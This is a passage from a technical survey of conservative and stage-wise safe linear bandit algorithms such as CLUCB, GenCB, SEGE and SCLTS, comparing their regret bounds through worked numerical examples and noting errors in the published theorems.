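The regret splits into two parts. Let n_T be the number of baseline rounds up to T, and Δ_h an upper limit on the amount by which the best action beats the baseline in any round. Then

Regret(T) ≤ (regret of linear UCB in the optimistic rounds) + n_T Δ_h.

The linear UCB argument applies unchanged to the optimistic rounds and gives the usual d√T log T for the first part, because CLUCB never removes x* from the candidates in step 1 and only postpones optimistic actions.

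To bound n_T, Kazerouni and colleagues look at the last baseline round, τ. Their bound uses r_l > 0, a lower limit on the baseline's expected reward in any round, and Δ_l ≥ 0, a lower limit on its gap to the best action. Let n be the number of baseline rounds before τ, and let M contain the optimistic rounds before τ as well as τ itself, where the optimistic action failed the test. If m is the size of M, then τ = n + m.

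Since the test failed at τ, moving the baseline rewards to one side gives

α Σ_{i≤τ} r_i < Σ_{i∈M} r_i − min_{θ∈E_τ} Σ_{i∈M} ⟨x_i, θ⟩,

where x_i is the optimistic action of round i. Adding and subtracting the true rewards of these actions turns the right-hand side into

Σ_{i∈M} (r_i − ⟨x_i, θ*⟩) + ( Σ_{i∈M} ⟨x_i, θ*⟩ − min_{θ∈E_τ} Σ_{i∈M} ⟨x_i, θ⟩ ).

The first sum is the actual loss from exploring, relative to the baseline. The best action beats the baseline by at least Δ_l, and the regret of an optimistic round is at most 2β_i w_i(x_i), so this sum is at most −mΔ_l + 2β_τ Σ w_i(x_i). The bracket is the gap between the optimistic actions' actual rewards and the values used for them in the test. It is also at most 2β_τ Σ w_i(x_i), because uncertainty about an action only shrinks as data come in. Half of the uncertainty term in the bound therefore comes from exploring, and half from having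 to prove that exploring met the reward constraint.

By Cauchy–Schwarz and the elliptical potential lemma, Σ w_i(x_i) is at most √(2dm log(1 + mL²/(λd))) when λ ≥ L². The left-hand side of the original inequality is at least αr_l(n + m). Putting these together and simplifying gives

αr_l n ≤ −m(Δ_l + αr_l) + 8d(√λ S + R) √m log(2m/δ).

Once learning is well advanced, each optimistic round adds at least about Δ_l + αr_l to the budget, so the negative term grows in proportion to m. The cost of learning grows only like √m log m. The right-hand side is therefore positive for only a limited range of m, and its maximum does not depend on T. An expression a√m − cm is never larger than a²/(4c), which is where the square of d comes from. After dealing with the logarithm, the conference version of the paper arrives at

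n_T ≤ 1 + 114d² (√λ S + R)² / (αr_l(Δ_l + αr_l)) · [ log( 62d(√λ S + R) / (√δ(Δ_l + αr_l)) ) ]²,

for λ ≥ max(1, L²) and expected rewards between 0 and 1. Anyone using the preprint by Kazerouni and colleagues should be careful here. Its theorem on baseline rounds leaves out the factor 1/(αr_l), although the proof contains it, and its regret theorem divides by Δ_l + αr_l twice.

How the cost depends on α is easiest to see when the baseline has a constant reward r and a constant gap Δ_b. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret from baseline rounds is then

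Δ_b d²/(αr(Δ_b + αr)) ≤ d²/(αr).

A poor baseline adds more regret in each round it is played, but the learner also needs fewer baseline rounds, because the best action refills the budget faster. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) lists the regret that the safety constraint adds to CLUCB in this simplified form, as d²/α up to logarithms. The simplification fails if the baseline's quality varies. If the baseline is optimal in some rounds and poor in others, Δ_l is zero while Δ_h is large, and the bound grows like 1/α².

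### What the bound is worth

With d = 4, R = S = L = λ = 1, δ = 0.001, α = 0.1, r_l = 0.5 and Δ_l = 0.1, √λ S + R is 2, αr_l is 0.05 and Δ_l + αr_l is 0.15. The factor in front of the squared logarithm is 114 × 16 × 4/(0.05 × 0.15), or about 973,000, and the squared logarithm is about 134. The bound on n_T, the number of baseline rounds, is therefore about 1.3 × 10⁸. If T is smaller than that, the bound is weaker than the trivial bound n_T ≤ T.

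Some of this comes from rounding up in the algebra. Keeping β_τ and the elliptical potential lemma in their original forms and maximising over m numerically gives about 6 million rounds. That is roughly 20 times fewer, but still far more than most applications run for.

In their own, very different simulation, Kazerouni and colleagues drew 100 actions in four dimensions from a standard normal distribution, kept all expected rewards positive, added noise with standard deviation 1 and made the tenth-best action the baseline. They ran CLUCB and linear UCB for 40,000 rounds with λ = 1 and δ = 0.001, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. CLUCB began by playing only the baseline, and this phase was shorter for larger α. The phase was very short compared with the whole run, and afterwards CLUCB's regret per round approached that of linear UCB. In the first 1,000 rounds CLUCB never broke the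 constraint, whereas linear UCB broke it in a substantial share of rounds, especially when α was small.

The simulated problem is easier than the worked example. With features drawn this way, the tenth-best action typically earns about 3 and the best about 5, so the baseline's reward and its gap from the best action are both large compared with the noise. Although the theorem does not strictly apply when rewards exceed 1, putting such values into its formula lowers the bound by a factor of about 100, which still leaves more than a million baseline rounds. The rest of the difference comes from the worst-case analysis.

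*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* reports, however, that CLUCB often plays the baseline for a very long time before it explores, and refines the test to shorten this initial phase.

Kazerouni and colleagues present their bound as a clear improvement on Wu and colleagues' because the regret it adds for safety does not grow with T, whereas Wu and colleagues' added regret contains log T. In practice the constants matter far more. Wu and colleagues' five-armed problem can be written as a linear bandit with d = 5. For T = 1,000,000 and δ = 1/T, the bound for Conservative UCB allows about 450,000 baseline rounds, and the bound for CLUCB allows nearly 4 × 10⁸. The log T factor would close that gap only at an extremely long horizon, so the linear theorem is the wrong one to use when the arms are separate.

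The safety guarantee still holds however many baseline rounds the learner plays, because it depends only on the confidence ellipsoid. The bound on n_T concerns only how much reward the learner may give up by being careful, and shows how this loss changes with α, the baseline and the dimension. Simulation is a better way to get an actual figure for a planned run.

### When the baseline's reward is unknown

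If the learner doesn't know what the baseline earns, it can't compute G or the floor. Kazerouni and colleagues handle this with a second algorithm, CLUCB2. (*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* uses the same name for its own, different algorithm.) The baseline rewards that the learner has actually collected appear on both sides of the cumulative constraint. Cancelling them as far as possible leaves

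(optimistic rewards) + α (baseline rewards collected) ≥ (1 − α)(baseline rewards passed up),

where the last bracket covers the rounds in which the learner played an optimistic action, including the one it is considering now. CLUCB2 replaces the left-hand side with its lowest plausible value and the right-hand side with its highest, and plays the optimistic action if the inequality still holds. For the baseline rewards collected, it uses r_l times the number of baseline rounds whenever that is higher than the lower limit from the ellipsoid. The learner must therefore still know some positive r_l.

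After 1,000 baseline rounds, an uncertainty of 0.05 about the baseline's reward per round means an uncertainty of 50 about the total reward from those rounds. Because of the cancellation, only a tenth of that, or 5, enters the test when α = 0.1.

CLUCB2 also learns from its baseline rounds, and it intersects each new ellipsoid with all the earlier ones. This makes the sets nested, as the proof requires, but it can make the computation harder. Kazerouni and colleagues expect that a user can drop the intersection once there are enough data, because the ellipsoids then become nested on their own.

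The bound on baseline rounds becomes

n_T ≤ 1 + 256d² (√λ S + R)² / (αr_l)² · [ log( 10d(√λ S + R) / (αr_l δ^{1/4}) ) ]².

In the worked example this is 5.4 × 10⁸, about four times the bound for a known baseline. Making the constraint stricter by reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies CLUCB's bound by about 15 and CLUCB2's by about 157. Not knowing the baseline's reward leaves the rate in T unchanged, as Kazerouni and colleagues say, but it makes the guarantee much weaker when α is small.

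The square appears because CLUCB2's proof has no Δ_l term. When the baseline's reward is known, each optimistic round contributes −(Δ_l + αr_l) to the key inequality. In CLUCB2's proof, the highest plausible baseline reward may be as high as the optimistic action's, so each optimistic round contributes only −αr_l.

This loss may not be necessary. When Wu and colleagues adapt Conservative UCB to an unknown baseline, the extra regret from the safety constraint keeps its 1/(αr) form and only a constant changes. Their proof uses the fact that once the learner has played the baseline often enough, it knows the baseline's reward to within a fraction of Δ_0, so most of the gap remains. This argument is harder to extend to linear bandits when the baseline action changes from round to round, since the learner may play one baseline action many times and still learn little about the next.

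Like the stage-wise test for an uncertain baseline, CLUCB2's test is stricter than necessary because it can use different parameters on its two sides. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) avoids this by testing the difference x − (1 − α)x_b, and also lets the user add a fixed reserve R_0 to the budget. A positive reserve lets the learner explore sooner, but the total reward can then fall up to R_0 below the usual floor.

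Some kinds of feedback require a different test. In a duelling bandit, the learner shows two items and observes only which one a user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that using CLUCB's test unchanged in this setting can lead to regret proportional to T, even if the baseline's quality is known exactly. Falling back on the baseline also gives the learner no information, because comparing the baseline with itself produces a 50/50 result. The paper's constraint scores each pair by its better item, so the learner can safely show the baseline next to an item it is still learning about.

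## Lowering the cost of a total-reward baseline

Conservative UCB and CLUCB return to the baseline whenever they cannot confirm that exploring is safe. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* shows that much of this caution is unnecessary. It simulates an idealised Conservative UCB that checks the cumulative constraint using the arms' true rewards. This version had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while the real Conservative UCB had far more, so most of the added regret came from loose estimates in the safety check. Later papers tighten those estimates, find better actions to play when the check fails, or change what the constraint requires.

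### A tighter estimate of past reward

CLUCB's test estimates the total reward of past optimistic actions and subtracts β_t w_t(z), where z is the sum of their feature vectors. With m such actions, w_t(z) can be as large as √m, and β_t grows like R√d, so the deduction can reach the order of R√(dm). The factor √d appears because the confidence ellipsoid must be valid in every direction at once.

For past rewards that is more protection than the learner needs. It has already received those rewards, and they differ from their expected total only by the sum of m noise terms. The new test therefore starts from the rewards received and deducts

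ψ(m) = R√(2mℓ) + ⅔ℓ,  with ℓ = log(3m²/δ),

whose main term does not depend on the dimension. Only the action x under consideration still needs the ellipsoid:

(baseline rewards) + (rewards received) − ψ(m) + min_{θ∈E_t} ⟨x, θ⟩ ≥ (1 − α) Σ_{i≤t} r_i.

With d = 100, R = 0.1, S = L = 1, λ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, the old deduction can be as large as 452, and the new one is 86. If each baseline round adds 0.025 to the budget, making up the largest possible difference takes nearly 15,000 baseline rounds.

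For separate arms, the gain depends on how the learner has spread its plays. In Wu and colleagues' five-armed problem, the old test deducted 221 after 800 plays of a single arm, and the new test would deduct 210. If the learner had spread the 800 plays evenly over four arms, the old test would have deducted 412 and the new one still 210.

The new test can also be looser, especially early on. In the disc example, CLUCB needed 23 baseline rounds before it could play its second optimistic action. The new test would need 57, because ψ(1) is 4.1, of which 3.8 comes from the term ⅔ℓ. This term comes from Freedman's inequality, which is meant for bounded noise. For R-sub-Gaussian noise, it is valid to subtract the square-root term alone, and the test would then need 19 baseline rounds. The test also relies on two high-probability statements, one about the ellipsoid and one about ψ, so allowing each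 a failure probability of δ/2 keeps the overall failure probability within δ.

### Playing the best action that passes

CLUCB considers only two actions in each round, the optimistic one and the baseline. The improved algorithm tests every available action and finds the one with the highest plausible reward among those that pass. It plays that action if its plausible reward exceeds the baseline's known reward, and otherwise plays the baseline. The name "refined CLUCB" distinguishes this algorithm from Kazerouni and colleagues' CLUCB2.

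Wu and colleagues fall back on the action with the highest lower limit, which favours actions the learner already knows well. In a linear bandit, these can be mediocre actions along a well-explored direction. Refined CLUCB instead favours an action that passes the baseline check and might still prove much better, so it can keep exploring while it builds its budget. In a linear simulation with the third-best action as the baseline, it played such in-between actions in 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds.

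The regret theorem does not show this benefit. Ignoring logarithms, it bounds the number of rounds without the optimistic action by 48d²(√λ S + R)²/(αr_l)². In the previous section's worked example, the coefficient of d²(√λ S + R)² is 19,200 for the refined algorithm, which is larger than the 15,200 in CLUCB's bound. The proof uses only the fact that each in-between action might be better than the baseline, so it cannot count the gap Δ_l for every exploratory round.

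The experiments are more encouraging. The synthetic tests covered 70 random problems with 40 runs each, and the following figures come from the problem on which the refinements helped least:

- With ten separate arms, α = 0.05 and a million rounds, the new estimate alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%.
- With 30 actions in 100 dimensions, the new choice of action cut regret by 38%. The new estimate added nothing on this problem, although it did help on average.

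Thirty random vectors in 100 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so under the linear model one action's reward gives little information about another's there. A further experiment used the Jester joke ratings, with 40 jokes, 35 features, α = 0.01 and 100,000 rounds. Refined CLUCB had less than half CLUCB's regret. The rewards came from a linear model fitted to the real ratings, so the experiment does not test whether real preferences are linear.

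### Checking only at intervals

A manager may review results every few weeks instead of after every customer. The checkpoint version of the constraint therefore requires the learner's total reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total only after rounds N, 2N, 3N and so on. This lets the learner count baseline rounds it has not yet played. If k rounds remain before the next checkpoint, playing the baseline in all of them would add at least αr_l k to the budget, so the learner adds this amount to the left-hand side of the test.

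If the baseline reward is constant and rewards are never negative, the learner can play any action in the first αN rounds. Even if it earns nothing in them, playing the baseline for the other (1 − α)N rounds just meets the floor. When this unrestricted period is long enough, the term that safety adds to the regret bound shrinks and finally disappears. With d = 4, α = 0.1 and the other constants of the previous section's worked example, however, the theorem requires checkpoints about 16 billion rounds apart.

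Much shorter intervals help in practice. On the Jester data, checkpoints at every 5% to 12% of the run brought regret closer to that of linear UCB. In a 20,000-round simulation with separate arms, the gap to UCB shrank as the checkpoints moved apart, but some of it remained even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the test still uses pessimistic estimates. The total reward fell below the floor between early checkpoints, as the relaxed constraint allows. If the intervals vary, the learner can plan for the shortest one. If someone else can choose the checkpoints without warning, the learner must again meet the floor in every round.

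### Constraining the rewards received

A company with debts has to pay them from the money it actually earns. Du and colleagues therefore constrain the realised rewards y_i:

Σ_{i≤t} y_i ≥ (1 − α) r t  for every t.

They require this with certainty, which is possible if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline's reward is a known constant r. A random baseline reward also works if it stays within a known interval above zero. The Gaussian noise in many linear bandit models breaks the assumption that rewards are bounded, and a single very negative reward could then exhaust any budget.

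GenCB adds one check to any ordinary bandit algorithm. Before each round, it tests whether the total reward so far would still meet the floor if the next action earned nothing. If so, the ordinary algorithm chooses the action. Otherwise, the learner plays the baseline. The test needs no confidence intervals. With α = 0.1, the learner plays the baseline nine times before its first exploratory round, and nine more times after each exploratory round that earns nothing. With α = 0.01, both numbers are 99.

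Neither the expected nor the realised constraint implies the other. Suppose r = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the floor is 45 after 100 rounds. A learner that plays an action with an expected reward of 0.4 in every round, but collects 50 by luck, meets the realised constraint and breaks the expected one. A learner that plays an action with an expected reward of 0.5 in every round, but collects only 40, meets the expected constraint and breaks the realised one. The realised constraint therefore protects against bad luck, but it also lets the learner explore more after good luck.

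If the ordinary algorithm has expected regret of at most B(T), GenCB's is at most B(T) plus a constant that does not depend on T. The proof again uses the last baseline round. Noise contributes a term of order √(m log T), which the steady surplus from exploration eventually exceeds. For linear bandits, the added regret has the same d² factor and dependence on α and the baseline gap as CLUCB's, but it does not depend on δ because the constraint always holds.

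Du and colleagues apply the approach to bandits with separate arms, linear bandits and problems where the learner picks a set of items at once. In linear simulations with 0/1 rewards, five to nine dimensions and α between 0.01 and 0.03, GenCB had clearly lower regret than CLUCB. But the two methods enforce different constraints, and the comparison left out refined CLUCB, whose test also starts from the rewards received.

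A variant for investors who dislike fluctuations scores each arm by multiplying its mean by ρ and subtracting its variance. Switching between arms adds more variance, so the guarantee requires ρ > 2/(αr). When α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, ρ must exceed 40, which is so large that variance hardly matters for rewards between 0 and 1.

### Making any bandit algorithm conservative

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large a budget an unconstrained algorithm needs. Suppose its regret after m rounds is at most C√m for every m, and let the baseline earn a constant r, which is Δ_b less than the best action. The best action beats the floor by Δ_b + αr a round, so after m rounds the algorithm has fallen below the floor by at most

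C√m − (Δ_b + αr)m.

This expression has a maximum of C²/(4(Δ_b + αr)), however long the run is. The learner can therefore play the baseline for

C²/(4αr(Δ_b + αr))

rounds and then run the unconstrained algorithm without any further checks. (Yang and colleagues leave out the 4, which makes the budget four times as large and the method safer than it needs to be.)

Wu and colleagues' BudgetFirst has the same two phases, but it plays the baseline long enough to cover the regret of the whole run. With C = 10, r = 0.5, α = 0.1, Δ_b = 0.1 and a million rounds, it plays the baseline 200,000 times, which adds 20,000 to the regret. The new calculation gives about 3,300 baseline rounds, which add about 330. A user who doesn't know Δ_b can set it to zero in the formula, which is always safe but raises the number of baseline rounds to 10,000.

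A second method, LCBCE, avoids this increase without knowing Δ_b. Like Conservative UCB, it uses lower confidence limits to decide when exploring is safe. The regret guarantee requires the total error of these limits to also stay within about C√m. For linear bandits, the test is the same as CLUCB's, so the framework gives a simpler and more general proof but does not reduce the number of baseline rounds. Implementations of LCBCE should use the condition in the paper's text, because the test in the printed pseudocode is wrong. Once the printed test sends the learner to the baseline, each baseline round makes the test harder to pass, so the learner never explores again.

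### How far the linear case is settled

The same calculation gives a lower bound. In the rounds when a conservative algorithm leaves the baseline, it is an ordinary bandit algorithm, so on some problem its regret after m such rounds is at least ξ√m, where ξ is proportional to d for linear bandits. At the worst m, its total is then ξ²/(4(Δ_b + αr)) below the floor. Only baseline rounds can cover this shortfall, at αr each, and every one of them adds Δ_b to the regret. For large enough T, the worst-case regret of any conservative algorithm is therefore at least of the order

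max( d√T, d²Δ_b/(αr(αr + Δ_b)) ).

Yang and colleagues assume here that the baseline's reward is unrelated to θ*. If the baseline is a fixed action in the linear model, its known reward gives the learner one equation for θ*, but this removes at most one of the d dimensions the learner must estimate.

CLUCB's upper bound has the same form, so when the baseline has a constant, known reward, the rate in d, α and Δ_b is known up to constant and logarithmic factors. A nearly optimal baseline adds little regret because each round that plays it loses little reward. If αr = 0.05, the factor multiplying d² is 3.3 for Δ_b = 0.01, 13 for Δ_b = 0.1 and 18 for Δ_b = 0.4.

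Wu and colleagues prove their lower bound of order K/(αr) for separate arms using only problems in which the factor Δ_b/(αr + Δ_b) is above 0.9, so leaving that factor out barely changes the bound. The new bound includes the factor and also covers good baselines.

With d = 4 and Δ_b = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the safety term exceeds d√T only for about the first 2,800 rounds. In the same setting, the proven bound on CLUCB's baseline rounds was about 130 million. The matching rates don't explain that difference, and they are little help in predicting how a particular run will go.

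The optimal rate is still unknown in some cases. The lower bound for a constant baseline does not show whether the 1/α² in CLUCB's bound is necessary when the baseline's quality varies or its reward is unknown. Yang and colleagues say that not knowing the reward changes regret only by a constant factor, but LCBCE takes the reward as an input, and they omit the version that estimates it. They also credit refined CLUCB with the optimal rate in their summary, although the published theorem for refined CLUCB gives only d²/α².

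### Limiting how much the learner can save up

All these methods allow a loss that grows with the length of the run. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, a learner may finish a million rounds 50,000 below the baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) allows an expected loss of only order log T relative to the baseline. The learner picks a set of items in each round and observes the loss of each item it picked. The paper's algorithm, DUET, mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm and doubles the learning algorithm's share when the observed advantage over the baseline is large enough.

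DUET also has regret of order √T, up to logarithms, against the best fixed set, even if an adversary chooses the losses. It needs a baseline that selects every item with positive probability, so that baseline rounds provide information about all of them. Hu and colleagues show that without such a baseline, keeping the loss relative to the baseline logarithmic can force a regret of order T/log T. DUET's protection is also weaker than CLUCB's in one respect, because it holds on average at any horizon fixed in advance, whereas CLUCB's holds throughout a single run with high probability.

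Another way to stop a long good period from paying for a long bad one is to apply the constraint to a sliding window. In *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, every h consecutive actions must form an allowed combination:

(x_{t−h+1}, …, x_t) ∈ 𝒞  for every t ≥ h.

With h = 1 this is a stage-wise constraint, and with h = T it covers the whole run. The learner knows the set 𝒞 in advance, so a cost budget for every ten rounds fits this form if the costs are known, but a floor on unknown reward does not. Since the learner already knows what is safe, the difficulty is moving from one action to another without breaking the constraint on the way.

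Suppose 𝒞 is convex and every rotation of an allowed window is also allowed, as with a budget on the window's total. Averaging all rotations of an allowed window then gives an allowed window that repeats a single action and has the same total reward. So repeating the best such action is optimal if h divides T, and otherwise its total reward is within O(h) of the best sequence's. However, the learner may be unable to reach that action. For example, a rule that all actions in a window must be identical is convex and unaffected by rotation, but it prevents the learner from ever changing its first action.

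The transition diameter D is the largest number of rounds the learner may need to switch from repeating one allowed action to repeating another. If D is finite, a version of linear UCB with few switches works as follows.

1. Among the actions that the learner may repeat indefinitely, choose the one with the highest plausible reward.
2. Repeat it until the determinant of V_t has doubled.
3. Choose again. If the action changes, follow an allowed transition of at most D rounds and leave the data from the transition out of the estimate.

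The determinant can double only about d log T times, so the regret is of order d√T + dD + h, up to logarithmic factors. For budgets and several other common constraints, D = h − 1 because each new action replaces one entry of the window. The regret is then of order d√T + dh, which remains d√T if the window is shorter than about √T rounds. Some regret proportional to D is unavoidable, but it is not known whether the factor d must multiply it.

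Limits on how fast actions may change can make D much larger. For example, the bound on D is 188 when h is 10, allowed actions lie up to 2 apart, and consecutive actions in the window, as well as the last and first, may differ by at most 0.1.

If the order of actions within a window matters, the best sequence may have to alternate between actions. The learner then treats its last h − 1 actions as a state and plans over all remaining rounds. The regret has the same form, with a diameter defined over all usable histories, but exact planning over a finite list of actions takes time exponential in h.

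In a recommendation test on data from 100 users of a video platform, the rule limited how often each category could appear within a window. Over 5,000 rounds, unconstrained linear UCB averaged a reward of 0.498 and broke the rule about 4,200 times. The planning method never broke it and averaged 0.484. A simpler method, which picked the most promising allowed action in each round without planning ahead, also never broke it and averaged slightly more, 0.488. But the planning method recomputed its policy only 57 times, while the simpler method did so in every round.

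## Keeping every round above a baseline

Under a stage-wise constraint, the learner can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a bad one, so it has to start close to the baseline and move away only as far as it can prove is safe. SEGE, SCLTS and SCLUCB all start this way, but they have different rules for when they have explored enough.

### Small random steps from a safe action

Khezeli and Bitar call the permitted loss b_0 − b the exploration budget, where b_0 is the known lower bound on the baseline's reward and b is the floor. Their algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), uses this budget to play mixtures

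(1 − ρ)x_s + ρU,

where x_s is an action that earns at least b_0 and U is a random point on the boundary of the action set. They assume that the action set is an ellipsoid. If its longest half-axis has length a, then x_s and U are at most 2a apart, so moving a fraction ρ of the way from one to the other changes the expected reward by at most 2ρaS. The mixture is therefore safe if

ρ ≤ (b_0 − b)/(2aS).

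In the running example, where the budget is 0.1, this allows ρ = 0.05. Each round of SEGE runs as follows.

1. Compute θ̂_t and a confidence ellipsoid for this round's risk δ_t.
2. Find the greedy action, which would be the best one if θ̂_t were the true parameter.
3. Play the greedy action if its lowest plausible reward is at least b and λ_min(V_t) is at least c√t, where the user chooses the constant c.
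4. Otherwise, find the action with the highest lower limit on its reward. Use it as x_s if that limit is at least b_0, and use the baseline if not. Then play the mixture.

Step 4 lets the learner explore around better actions as its data improve, which reduces the reward lost to exploration. But ρ stays fixed, even when the data would justify larger steps.

The computation is easy because the greedy action on an ellipsoid has a closed-form formula and step 4 is a standard convex problem. The joint maximisation in linear UCB, by contrast, is NP-hard in general.

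### Why greedy play works on an ellipsoid

SEGE does not use optimism, so it relies on the eigenvalue test in step 3 to keep θ̂_t accurate in every direction. If x is the greedy action, it looks at least as good as x* under θ̂_t, and its true loss is therefore at most

⟨x* − x, θ* − θ̂_t⟩ ≤ ‖x* − x‖ ‖θ* − θ̂_t‖.

When the action set is an ellipsoid, a small error in θ̂_t moves the greedy action by a proportionally small distance, so the loss in reward is at most a constant times the squared error. On the unit disc, for example, if the estimate points 0.1 radians away from θ*, the greedy action earns about 0.5% less than the best reward.

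The squared error is at most β_t²/λ_min(V_t), which is of order log t/√t once the eigenvalue test passes. Summing this over the greedy rounds gives a total of order √T log T. Keeping λ_min above c√t takes about c√T/(ρ²σ²) exploratory rounds, where σ² is the smallest variance of U in any direction. Each exploratory round adds at most a constant to the regret, so the total expected regret is of order √T log T. The result requires that the risks δ_t shrink no faster than exp(−K√t) for some constant K, and the schedule 6δ/(π²t²) from the discussion of safety requirements meets this condition.

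The argument depends on the curved boundary. On a polygon, a tiny change in θ̂_t can move the greedy action from one corner to another, so the loss may be proportional to the error itself. The regret bound for the same eigenvalue test is then only of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms.

Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB on a disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 1), with θ* = (0.6, 0.8) and noise of standard deviation 1. The baseline's expected reward was 2.24 and the best action's was 2.4. The floor was set at 80% of the baseline's expected reward. SEGE stayed above the floor in every round of all 250 runs, while CLUCB fell below it in early rounds, which its cumulative constraint allows. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, but its growth then slowed.

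This problem suits SEGE because the budget of 0.448 a round allows ρ = 0.224. Each exploratory round then adds about 0.025 to λ_min. With c = 0.5, as in the simulation, greedy play can begin after about 400 rounds, compared with about 160,000 if ρ were 0.05, as in the running example.

### SCLUCB and SCLTS round by round

Moradipari and colleagues replace greedy play with optimism or Thompson sampling, so the action set no longer has to be an ellipsoid, but it must be convex and bounded and contain the unit ball. Let r_t be the baseline's known reward in round t, with r_l ≤ r_t ≤ r_h, and let κ_l be a lower bound on the gap between the best action's reward and the baseline's. This bound is written Δ_l in the analysis of CLUCB. The optimistic version, SCLUCB, takes the following steps in each round.

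1. Compute θ̂_t, V_t and the confidence ellipsoid.
2. Form the estimated safe set, which contains every action x with ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ − β_t w_t(x) ≥ (1 − α)r_t.
3. If this set is not empty and λ_min(V_t) ≥ k_t, where k_t = (2Lβ_t/(κ_l + αr_l))², play the action in the set with the highest plausible reward.
4. Otherwise, play the conservative action (1 − ρ)x_b + ρζ_t, where x_b is the baseline action, ζ_t is a random vector of length 1 with mean zero, and ρ = αr_l/(S + r_h).

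SCLTS, the Thompson sampling version, draws a parameter θ̃_t in step 3 and plays the action in the estimated safe set that is best under θ̃_t.

The conservative action is safe because ⟨ζ_t, θ*⟩ is never below −S. Its expected reward is therefore at least

(1 − ρ)r_t − ρS = r_t − ρ(r_t + S),

which is at least (1 − α)r_t whenever ρ ≤ αr_t/(S + r_t). The right-hand side of this condition increases with r_t, so αr_l/(S + r_l) is small enough for every round, and the algorithm's ρ is no larger than that. The proof uses no data and holds for every θ* of length at most S, so the conservative action is safe with certainty. In the running example ρ is 0.1/1.5, or 1/15. The conservative action earns 0.467 on average and at least 0.424.

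Every action played in step 3 is safe as long as θ* lies in the ellipsoid. The eigenvalue test instead ensures that x* is available. The lowest plausible reward of x* is at most 2β_t w_t(x*) below its true reward, and w_t(x*) is at most L/√λ_min(V_t). Since the reward of x* exceeds the floor by at least κ_l + αr_l, x* is in the estimated safe set once 2β_t L/√λ_min(V_t) ≤ κ_l + αr_l. Solving for λ_min(V_t) gives the threshold k_t, so the estimated safe set cannot be empty once λ_min(V_t) reaches k_t.

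With x* available, the usual regret proofs for linear UCB and Thompson sampling apply to the rounds in step 3. For SCLTS with standard normal draws, the sample is optimistic with probability at least about 16%. The regret in these rounds is of order d√T log T for SCLUCB and, up to a factor of √(log d), d^(3/2)√T log^(3/2) T for SCLTS.

### How many conservative rounds are needed

Each conservative round adds at least ρ²σ_ζ² on average to the data in every direction, where σ_ζ² is the smallest variance of ζ_t in any direction. A concentration inequality for random matrices limits the effect of bad luck. After N conservative rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ,

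λ_min(V_t) ≥ ρ²σ_ζ²N − h√(8N log(d/δ)),  h = 2ρ(1 − ρ)L + 2ρ².

In the last conservative round, λ_min is still below k_T. Solving for N gives

N ≤ k_T/(ρ²σ_ζ²) + 8h² log(d/δ)/(ρ⁴σ_ζ⁴) + h√(8k_T log(d/δ))/(ρ³σ_ζ³).

k_T depends on the horizon only through β_T², so the count grows like log T. (The printed theorem has 2 instead of 8 in the middle term, but its derivation gives 8.) The number of exploratory rounds in SEGE grows like √T because greedy play requires an increasingly accurate estimate of all of θ*. SCLUCB only requires λ_min to be high enough to certify x* as safe, because its optimistic action choices provide the rest of the exploration.

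The step from √T to log T, which Moradipari and colleagues present as a major improvement, doesn't change the order of the total regret, because the other rounds already contribute at least √T log T to the upper bound. Any benefit has to come from the constants, and these are large.

In the running example, with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, suppose ζ_t is uniform on the unit circle, so that σ_ζ² = 1/2. SCLTS replaces δ with δ/(4T) in β_t, which makes β_T about 1.70 and k_T about 200. The bound on the number of conservative rounds is then about 360,000, or 245,000 with the printed constant. Both figures far exceed the 10,000 rounds in the run.

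CLUCB's bound was also far above its horizon, but CLUCB did much better in practice than its bound suggested. SCLTS's own rule, however, would make it play the conservative action in all 10,000 rounds. The rule allows other actions only once λ_min reaches a threshold, which rises from about 170 to 200 during the run. On average, N conservative rounds raise λ_min only to about 1 + N/450, which is 23 after 10,000 rounds, and even with the luckiest draws it could not exceed 46. SCLTS's regret would be about 1,740, compared with 1,400 for a company that kept the baseline and never learned anything. The test would first pass after roughly 100,000 rounds, and SCLTS could beat the baseline only in runs longer than about 120,000.

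Even over a million rounds, whether SCLTS or SEGE is better depends on the settings. In this example, SCLTS would need about 100,000 conservative rounds. SEGE would need about 400,000 exploratory rounds to meet its eigenvalue test with c = 0.5, but only about 80,000 with c = 0.1, though the smaller c makes its greedy play less accurate.

The number of conservative rounds also depends strongly on α. Since ρ is proportional to α, the information from each conservative round shrinks like α². The number of rounds therefore grows like α^−2 if κ_l is well above αr_l. If κ_l is set to zero, as Moradipari and colleagues suggest when the gap is unknown, the threshold k_t also grows like α^−2, so the number of rounds grows like α^−4. In the example, reducing α from 0.2 to 0.02 multiplies the bound by about 160 if the user knows that κ_l is 0.14, and by about 5,800 if the user sets it to zero.

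The bound depends more strongly on the dimension d than the paper's summary suggests. Since ζ_t has length 1, its variances along d perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so σ_ζ² is at most 1/d. Because k_T also grows with d, the leading term is of order d² log T.

### Why the eigenvalue test is so strict

The eigenvalue test measures accuracy in the direction the learner estimates least accurately, but certifying x* only requires accuracy along x*. In the running example, the baseline points within about one degree of the best action, so conservative rounds explore almost the right direction. After about 370 of them, x* is in the estimated safe set. The learner can't check this directly because it doesn't know which action is x*. Under the eigenvalue test, it has to wait until every direction is well explored.

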